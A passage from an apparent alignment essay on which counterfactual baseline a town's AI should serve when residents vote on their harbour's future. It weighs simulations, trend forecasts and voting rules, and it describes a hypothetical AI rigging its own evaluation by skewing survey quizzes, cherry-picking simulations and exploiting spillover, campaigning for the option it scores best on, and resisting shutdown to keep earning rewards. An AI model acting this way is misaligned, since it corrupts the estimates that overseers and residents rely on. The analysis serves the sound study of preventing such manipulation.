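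People chose their original feed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is what one would expect if the no-AI and restart baselines differ, since people who lose the algorithm today keep the opinions it has shaped. If the council turned its AI off for two months and then held a poll, it would estimate the restart baseline, even if it called the result "opinion without AI".

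### Simulating the drift

Instead of keeping people away from a system, researchers can try to learn how people's preferences change and then simulate a different history. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for systems that recommend content. Their model takes a record of what a user was shown and what the user chose. From this it estimates the user's current preferences, u, and predicts the next choice, x, from a new list of items, s:

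P(x | s, history) = Σ_u P(x | u, s) × P(u | history)

To simulate another recommender, the researchers have it produce a list. They then draw the user's choice from this formula, add it to the history and repeat. Running the simulation many times gives a range of paths the user's preferences might have taken.

Ideally, the natural path would be that of someone who could access and process all content directly. No such person exists, so the researchers roughly approximated having no recommender by using one that picks items at random. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment showed that random choices can also change people's tastes, so a council AI that sent out leaflets at random would not be equivalent to having no AI in the town.

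Carroll and colleagues tested the model on simulated users because they could compare its estimates with users' true preferences only in simulation. They trained it on 7,500 sequences of ten choices each. Its forecast of how preferences would shift under the random recommender looked similar to the true shift, but it was less accurate about how people with those natural preferences would judge other recommenders. For a recommender trained in the simulation solely to maximise engagement, the model estimated a total rating of 1.48, when the true rating was −1.83. It still correctly ranked that recommender below one trained to keep preferences near their natural and initial paths.

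The researchers caution that real people are more complicated, and that how their preferences change also depends on their beliefs about the world. The method also needs a correct account of how preferences lead to choices. For the harbour, that would mean knowing whether a resident who keeps asking about mooring fees wants a marina or is afraid of getting one.

### Extending a trend, and how the error grows

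If the council has no such records but does have old polls, it can fit a trend to opinion before deployment and extend it forward. The calculation doesn't involve the AI, and the AI can't alter polls that others have already published.

Gallup's figures on interracial marriage show how extending a past trend can work for decades and then fail. Approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968, or 1.6 points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 66% in 1997, when Gallup measured 64%, but more than 100% by 2019. A curve that levels off would stay below 100%, but an analyst in 1968 couldn't have known where it would level off, or whether approval would keep rising at all.

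More sophisticated forecasting methods can also miss a change of direction. Language models have predicted past results of the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, about twice as well as standard time-series methods. But OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly predicted the direction of the 2024 results, which were too recent to be in its training data. It predicted that attitudes would keep becoming more liberal, but they had become less liberal.

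Errors like these grow as the imagined world gets further from the last real observation. Suppose that unpredictable events move opinion by a typical amount σ each year, and that the estimated trend is off by a typical amount s per year. If the two are independent, the typical error after t years is

√(σ² × t + s² × t²)

Random events partly cancel out, so their contribution grows with the square root of time. A mistake in the trend repeats every year, so its contribution grows in proportion to time. If σ is 2 points and s is 1 point (both invented values), and the projection gives the port 53% against the ferry terminal, the council could rely on the projected winner as follows.

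| Years since the worlds parted | Typical error | Chance that the port really would have won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 91% |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 67% |
| 10 | 11.8 points | 60% |
| 20 | 21.9 points | 55% |

After twenty years, the estimate is little better than a coin toss. The formula also leaves out people who would have moved to a different town and proposals that would never have reached a ballot, so it probably overstates the estimate's accuracy. Small mistakes can also build on each other in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, because it treats each simulated choice as a fact when predicting the next.

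This error is much smaller for the restart baseline. If the comparison begins three months before a vote, the same formula gives a typical error of about one point. A frozen ballot has no error of this kind, however old it is, because it is not an estimate of what residents would think later.

### Simulated residents

Language models seem to offer a way around the missing data. The council could give a model a description of each resident and the events of the imagined year, then have it predict how that resident would vote. The model would produce an answer whether the imagined year had no AI or a neutral AI.

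*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) has GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either answer a survey question as one member of a demographic group or estimate the distribution of the whole group's answers. The survey dates from 2022 and the model's training data run to October 2023, so those data may include summaries of the results. A close match could therefore come from memorization, which would not help estimate a vote that never took place.

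Predicting how opinions change in discussion is harder still. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviews 1,980 simulated discussions on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Each had five AI agents, and the experiments covered 11 configurations of leading models. Before and after the discussion, the agents rated statements about the issue and ranked possible policies. A measure called the Deliberative Reason Index then compared every pair of participants, i and j:

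DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|

Here n is the number of pairs, ρ(C_i, C_j) is how closely the two participants' ratings of the statements agree, and ρ(P_i, P_j) is how closely their policy rankings agree. The index is highest when each pair agrees on conclusions to the same degree as on reasons. It usually rises during a successful human deliberation.

The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose only a little, and mainly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views spread further apart as they talked, whereas people's views usually converge. Giving the agents different personas didn't produce the human pattern.

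These defects are serious for a vote. A simulated town that starts with too little disagreement may turn a 55–45 split into a landslide, and the 3% who want the salt marsh back may disappear. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the discussions sound fine.

A model trained on recent text has another drawback for the no-AI baseline, since AI systems helped write some of that text and influenced the people who wrote the rest. Researchers have begun to train models only on text from before a fixed date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them, including Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, TypewriterLM, whose training text ends at 1913, and TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text ends at 1875. All of them predict text from after their cut-off less well than text from before it, as expected if their training data contains little later knowledge.

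These models are still poor substitutes for people from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could answer as somebody from a particular time and place would have, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. On questions that required writing a new passage, GPT-5.6, an ordinary commercial model, had the best score, 71.7 on a scale where authentic answers average 90. The conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9, although the basic version did better than the other open models when measured by the probability it assigned to the authentic answers. The commercial models tended towards caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and women who were too pious.

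Underwood and colleagues also point out that published writing mostly records the experience of elites. A model trained on the town's archives would reproduce the opinions of people who wrote to the newspaper much more accurately than those of the people who gutted the fish. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) say in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably keep out information from after 1930. They add that even the answers of a model trained only on old text don't establish what people at the time believed.

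To estimate opinion just before chatbots became common, a model would need a training cut-off around 2022. That is harder to arrange than a cut-off of 1930, because English texts from before 1931 are readily available for training and most later ones are still in copyright. The training data would also contain nothing about the year after deployment, so somebody would have to describe the collapse of the catch to the model and decide how to word the description.

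### Biasing the estimate

The counterfactual construction stops the AI from changing what the town would have decided, but the AI may still be able to change the council's estimate of it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how the designers score it. If the AI is aiming at the true counterfactual vote, a biased estimate only leads it to build the wrong harbour by its own standard. But suppose the designers have no access to the true answer and score the AI on an estimate instead:

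target = f(D)

where D is the evidence and f is the statistical method or simulation. If the AI's conduct affects D, or if the AI runs f, the target is riggable again.

The AI can't send leaflets to the residents whom the council kept away from it, but it can campaign especially hard among their neighbours and relatives. In the earlier example, this kind of spillover raised the comparison group's support for the marina from 30% to 40%. The council would take the increase as evidence of what the town wanted without AI. Spillover only blurred Twitter's results, but here the AI could exploit it.

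The AI can also bias the informed-electorate model more subtly. If it writes the quiz that decides who counts as well informed, it can ask mostly about the marina's rental income and berth prices. People who like the marina will then score highest, and the model will assign their preferences to everybody else, even if every question is accurate and every answer is marked honestly.

Simulations are even easier to bias, because they involve many small choices. Yakura and colleagues warn that decisions about prompts, which responses to keep and which questions to ask can create a contrast that a study then reports as a finding. Suppose the marina wins in 30% of unbiased simulations of a year without the AI. An AI that favours the marina can run five simulations, report the one it likes best, and show a marina victory 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Even without deliberate selection, training can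 reward behaviour that the estimate happens to make look better than it is, as Carroll and colleagues' learned model did for the engagement-maximising recommender.

The council can prevent much of this by settling the method before deployment. In his work on matching, Sekhon chose all his models for how well they balanced the two groups' backgrounds, before he estimated any effect on votes, so he couldn't favour a model for its result. The council could likewise fix the survey questions, the prompts and the number of simulations in advance, and pay somebody other than the AI's supplier to collect the data. It should also keep the AI from knowing which residents are in the comparison group, though a system that talks to everyone else in town may soon work that out.

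An outsider can test the method on votes that did take place, for example by hiding the result of another town's harbour ballot and trying to recover it. Success would increase confidence in f but wouldn't prove that D is uncorrupted, because nobody in the other town had a reason to tamper with the evidence.

The estimate can also influence residents who see it before they vote. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern model and predict its moral judgements. Those who used Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the modern model's users lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. Residents who talk to a simulation of their town as it would be without AI might likewise revise their view of the town and vote accordingly. The council would do better to keep the estimate sealed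 until the ballot closes, then publish the data and code so that anyone who doubts the result can rerun it.

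## One vote under every baseline, and rules for combining them

Suppose the council knows the exact result of every imagined vote. It would still have to decide which one to follow. The town now has four plans for its harbour: keep the fishing port, turn the quays into a public park, build housing on them, or sell the site to a private developer. Each resident has one vote, and the plan with the most votes wins, even without a majority (the plurality rule). The town's figures are invented.

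On the day the council switches the AI on, 36% of residents support the port, 30% the park, 24% housing and 10% the sale. The vote takes place five years later. With or without AI, two points of support move from the port to the park each year as fishing families retire. A neutral AI would tell residents what the park would cost to maintain and how many people are waiting for homes, which would move 12 points from the park to housing over the five years. The actual AI instead campaigns for the sale, because a sale takes little more than a contract and the AI therefore expects its highest score from it. Each year, its leaflets and conversations move four points from the park and two from housing to the sale.

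| World | Port | Park | Housing | Sale | Winner | Causes of change it admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen opinion | 36 | 30 | 24 | 10 | Port | None |
| No AI | 26 | 40 | 24 | 10 | Park | Natural drift |
| Neutral AI | 26 | 28 | 36 | 10 | Housing | Drift and even-handed information |
| Restart after year four | 26 | 24 | 16 | 34 | Sale | Drift and four years of campaigning |
| Actual vote | 26 | 20 | 14 | 40 | Sale | Drift and five years of campaigning |

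For the restart baseline, support after four years is 28% for the port, 22% for the park, 16% for housing and 34% for the sale. If the AI is silent in the fifth year, two more points move from the port to the park, and the sale still wins. If the AI had fallen silent after year two, the park would have won with 32%, ahead of the port at 26% and the sale at 22%. If it had fallen silent after year three, the park and the sale would have tied at 28%. By the end of year four, the park would need six years of silence to draw level with the sale, assuming the campaign's effects last.

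The baselines sometimes agree. The port stays ahead of the park for the first 18 months of drift, so frozen opinion and no AI would give the same answer in a vote held within a year. If neutral information moved fewer than eight points from the park to housing, the park would win in the neutral world too.

The counting rule has to stay the same under every baseline, because it can also change the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates how the same individual rankings can produce different group rankings under different rules. In the frozen ballot, 34% of residents want housing or the sale. If residents who prefer the park to the port make up more than 20 of those 34 percentage points, the park would win a run-off between the two, and the port's victory would depend on the plurality rule as much as on the date.

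### The same figures as limits

So far each baseline has served as a target, but the council could also use one to limit the AI's influence. A simple measure of the distance between two results is the percentage of residents who would have to change their vote to turn one into the other.

With a frozen-opinion limit, an AI that leaves residents alone for five years ends up 10 points from the baseline, so the limit rewards it for blocking their drift from the port to the park. A no-AI limit doesn't penalize that drift, but an AI that has informed residents neutrally ends up 12 points from the baseline, so the limit rewards it for undoing what they learned.

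Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal to prevent this kind of offsetting by continuing to reward the agent for every state in which its task is complete. At a penalty of one unit per point, the council could reward the AI with a little over 12 units for every year that residents stay informed. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Continuing rewards also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since the rewards would stop.

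The campaign for the sale puts actual opinion 30 points from each of the frozen, no-AI and neutral baselines. The sale has 10% support in all three and 40% in the actual vote, and no other plan has gained support. A limit based on any of these baselines would therefore count the whole campaign, though each would reward the AI for moving opinion back to a different baseline. A restart limit taken after year four counts only six points.

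### Averaging the worlds

If no single baseline should decide the outcome, the council could average the results from the frozen, no-AI and neutral worlds. With equal weights, the park gets 32.7%, the port 29.3%, housing 28% and the sale 10%. This is like holding one election among the residents of all three worlds. The park wins because it does fairly well in each of them. It never comes lower than second, and its lowest share is 28%, compared with 26% for the port and 24% for housing.

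But somebody has to defend the equal weights. If the neutral world has weight *w* and the other two split the rest evenly, the shares are

park = 35 − 7*w*, housing = 24 + 12*w*

and housing overtakes the park once *w* passes 11/19, or about 58%. If the frozen world has more than about 57% instead, with the rest again split evenly, the port wins. A council that knew these results could choose any of the three winners and then find a respectable reason for the weights, for example that informed opinion ought to count for 60%.

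Averaging also gives weight to known mistakes. Some residents of the no-AI world support the park only because nobody has told them what it costs. Neutral AI corrects that error, but averaging across the baselines partly restores it.

Averaging does keep the AI from influencing the target, as long as the AI can't affect any world in the average. Adding the restart world with a quarter of the weight would give the AI some influence. The park would still win, with 30.5%, but every four points of support that the AI moved before the restart would move the average by one point.

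### Acting only when every version of the town agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which doesn't require weights. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the reward function of cognitive state θ. The AI's policy must have an expected total reward at least as high as that of inaction, π_noop, under every reward function a person might come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better under one reward function and at least as good under all the others.

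In one of the paper's examples, a person's present self gives the AI 5 points per step for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Influence would turn them into somebody who gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Both selves prefer inaction, yet an AI that adds up the ratings the person gives at each step will keep influencing them, because 20 is more than 5. Unambiguous desirability forbids this influence without assuming that one self's points are worth the same as the other's.

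In the harbour case, θ can stand for what the town as a whole might come to want.

| What the AI does | Port-minded town | Park-minded town | Housing-minded town | Sale-minded town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refits the port | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Builds the park | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Builds housing | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Sells the site | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Mends the sea wall | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

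All four plans on the ballot fail. The port-minded town would rather the AI did nothing than build the park, and the park-minded town doesn't want money spent on a refit. Only mending the sea wall passes, and once the wall is repaired, the AI has nothing left to do. Carroll and colleagues get the same result for Bob, Diana and Derek, where inaction is the only policy the rule allows. They call this overly conservative, but suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

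The rule can also permit too many options. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore lets the AI encourage either career but gives no basis for choosing between them. If the quays were about to collapse and every version of the town scored inaction at 0, all four harbour plans would likewise pass. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule among the selves might divide the gains fairly, but that brings back the problem of weighing one self against another.

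This rule is less neutral than it looks, for two reasons. It compares everything with inaction, which builds in a no-AI baseline. It also covers every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, including states that only manipulation would produce. The sale-minded town exists because of the AI's campaign, but it can veto a plan just as the others can. A more persuasive AI would therefore seem to face more vetoes, since it could bring about more kinds of town.

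### Different baselines for different questions

The council could use each baseline for a different purpose instead of blending them. One reason is that changes of mind differ in kind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and recommends different technical methods for each. It also concedes that a gradual shift can be hard to classify, because people may have stopped considering all the information in front of them or may have been working out what they really thought.

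Sorting the harbour changes by cause doesn't produce a new baseline. If the council accepts drift and honest learning but rejects campaigning, it gets the neutral world's 26/28/36/10, and housing wins. Sorting by question is more promising. *Constructive Alignment* points out that people have preferences at several layers and that it is unclear which should have authority. The council might answer that this depends on the question.

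The town could use the frozen ballot for commitments that residents want to protect from a passing mood, such as whether to sell the site. Only 10% supported a sale at deployment, so the town would keep it. The town could then use the neutral baseline to choose what to build there, which would result in public housing. It could use a restart baseline to detect sudden campaigning, which that baseline does well, but not to choose a plan.

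This uses the strengths of each baseline better than averaging does, but the council has to decide which baseline applies to each question. If the fishing families persuade the council that closing a 300-year-old port is as permanent as selling the land, the frozen ballot decides that question too, and the port wins. If the council decides instead that an AI should have no part in questions about the town's character, even as a neutral adviser, the no-AI baseline applies and the park wins. The categories are harder to manipulate if the council writes them down before anybody knows which plan each one favours, and defines them by general features, such as whether a later council could reverse the decision.

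### A vote on the baseline

If nobody says who should make such choices, the AI may make them itself. Du (2026) tested this on a smaller problem in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each had to recommend one of five options to two users. The users' ratings were random numbers in one experiment and real film ratings in another. In the 1,200 most important cases, two standard rules disagreed. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating of the two is highest, to avoid leaving either user very unhappy.

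When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended an option in 93 to 98% of these cases. When it told them to leave the trade-off to the users and consult them first, they recommended an option in only one of 3,600 responses. When it let them choose, they always did, but different models tended towards different outcomes. All three could apply either rule perfectly when asked, so lack of skill doesn't explain the differences. Choosing a restaurant is very different from choosing a counterfactual world, and the cautious responses came from an explicit instruction. Still, if a council only tells its AI to do what the town would want, it has probably let the AI choose the baseline.

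A vote by residents on the baseline would need a baseline of its own, because the AI can sway that vote too. Suppose everyone knows the results in the first table, and each resident votes for the baseline that gives them their favourite plan. Each baseline then wins the vote held under it. On the day of deployment, frozen opinion wins with the votes of the 36% who want the port. In the no-AI world, the no-AI baseline wins with the votes of the 40% who want the park. The neutral baseline wins in the neutral world with 36%, and restart wins in the restart world with 34%.

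*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* treats a rule as inconsistent in a sense if it picks a different rule when used to choose among rules. All four baselines pass that test here, so it doesn't help the council choose between them. A baseline could fail if residents judged the baselines on their merits instead. For instance, the January voters might think that informed opinion should overrule their own.

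A high threshold for changing the baseline would at least slow the AI down. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study how large a majority a society should require for change. They call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule would beat it in a vote held under the rule itself, and find that sometimes no such rule exists. For example, 60% of residents can vote to replace simple majority rule with a two-thirds requirement, but a later 60% majority can't vote to change it back. In the published version, Barbera and Jackson (2004) call constitutions "dangerously simplistic" if they use the same rule for amendments as for ordinary business.

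In the harbour example, the actual AI's campaign gives the sale a plurality by the end of year four. If switching to a baseline that favours the sale requires two-thirds of the vote, the sale's supporters still fall short after nine years, with 64%, and reach the threshold in the tenth, with 70%. The threshold delays the switch by about six years, but it also makes abandoning a baseline that has turned out badly just as hard.

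In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005), Dietrich proposes a way to respect people's views about procedures without first electing a procedure. Each person names the procedure they think is right, whether or not it helps their favourite option. Each person's procedure counts as one vote for the option it would select, and the option with the most votes wins. In Dietrich's example, 30 people elect one of four candidates. Fourteen believe in plurality voting, and eight believe in each of two other systems. Plurality voting is the most popular procedure and would elect candidate 1, but both other systems would elect candidate 2, who therefore wins by 16 to 14.

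The same method could work for baselines when some of them lead to the same decision. In the earlier harbour story, frozen opinion and a neutral AI both led to the port, while a world without AI led to the ferry terminal. If 30% of residents believe in the frozen baseline, 25% in the neutral one and 45% in the no-AI one, the port wins with 55%, even though the no-AI baseline has the most supporters. With the four plans here, every baseline has a different winner, so the method becomes an ordinary vote on baselines.

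It also depends on honesty, and Dietrich admits that it is highly manipulable. A resident who wants the park can claim to believe in the no-AI baseline. Dietrich suggests collecting people's views on procedures once, for a whole class of decisions, before anyone knows which decisions will come up. For the town, that means asking about baselines before deployment and before the harbour plans exist. Fishing families may still guess that frozen opinion favours them, but they can't be sure it will on every future question.

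Voting on the baseline before deployment keeps the AI out of that choice. But the vote itself uses frozen opinion as a baseline, and it can become outdated for the usual reasons. More elaborate methods also need a starting point. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes "rule picking rules" that select from any set of voting rules, but someone still has to choose the rule picking rule. Dietrich doubts that turning to the choice of procedure usually helps, because a group that can't agree on a procedure is unlikely to agree on how to choose one, and procedures are often more numerous and complicated than the original options. At some point the town has to start from a decision that it didn't derive from another one. An honest vote before the AI arrives is a reasonable place to start, especially if the town agrees on a date for reviewing it.

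### Whether a hypothetical vote can bind anyone

Suppose the council adopts the neutral baseline and the AI starts building housing. A resident objects that she and most of her neighbours never voted for housing. She may not be satisfied to hear that they would have voted for it under the neutral baseline.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), made this objection to John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract has no binding force of its own, not even a weak one, because it is "no contract at all." Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell at that price on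 Wednesday.

The painting example closely parallels the no-AI baseline. Residents of the no-AI world choose the park without knowing what it costs. Actual residents who have since found out are in the same position as the painting's owner on Tuesday, and the fact that they would have agreed to the park before they knew is a poor reason to make them pay for it.

The neutral baseline is easier to defend, because its imagined voters know more than the real ones. But another of Dworkin's examples applies to it. Halfway through a hand of poker, the players find a card is missing, and one refuses to abandon the hand because he is about to win. The others can say he would have agreed to abandon it if they had raised the matter beforehand. But their real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair, and his imaginary agreement adds nothing to it. Likewise, if the waiting list for homes is a good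 reason to build housing, the council can tell residents about the list.

Dworkin does give hypothetical consent some weight. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him blood if there is every reason to think he would agree, because his likely agreement shows what he was inclined to want at the time. Similarly, if a storm broke through the sea wall at three in the morning, an AI could act on what residents would say if it woke them, but when a decision takes five years, it can ask them.

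The comparison with contracts isn't exact, because an ordinary vote binds the people who lost it, and they didn't agree to the result either. But they can't deny that the town held the vote and counted their ballots. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) builds a formal framework around the idea that people care how a group reaches a decision as well as what it decides. In this framework, a demand can concern the outcome, the rule that produced it, or both, so a decision can reproduce the right outcome without meeting a demand about the rule. An AI that builds exactly what a fair vote would have chosen still fails residents who wanted to vote.

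Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that hypothetical agreement can justify a political principle, but only actual consent entitles the state to enforce it. If somebody weeds your garden unasked, he can't make you pay $25 just because you would have agreed to that price. Stark is writing about the general principles idealised people would accept, which differs from forecasting votes on a harbour. But her distinction suggests that a baseline could give the council a good reason to propose housing without giving it permission to build.

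She also separates hypothetical consent from actual consent about a hypothetical situation, such as promising to drive a friend to the airport if his car is still being repaired. A vote on baselines before deployment is actual consent. If residents really agree that the AI should follow the neutral baseline, they have authorised that baseline's results in advance, and Dworkin himself calls a real prior agreement a powerful argument for honouring it.

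To cover people who arrive later and questions nobody had in mind, the council could have residents vote to accept or reject each plan derived from the baseline. This would restore some of the AI's influence, because it could help defeat a proposal, but it could not put the sale on the ballot.

Whether the AI gains from a rejection then depends on what happens next. Suppose the AI expects to score 60 if the town builds housing, 90 if it sells the site and 20 if the harbour stays as it is. If rejecting housing leads to an open vote, which the sale would win, the AI gains 30 points. If it leaves the harbour alone, the AI loses 40.

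Leaving the harbour alone is therefore the safer fallback, but it favours the port. After five years of campaigning, only 14% of actual residents rank housing first. The 26% who want the port will vote no, since that keeps it open. Another 40% favour the sale, and if residents making up 25 of those 40 percentage points also vote no, the proposal fails with 51% against it. The town then keeps the port, which wins only under the frozen-opinion baseline.
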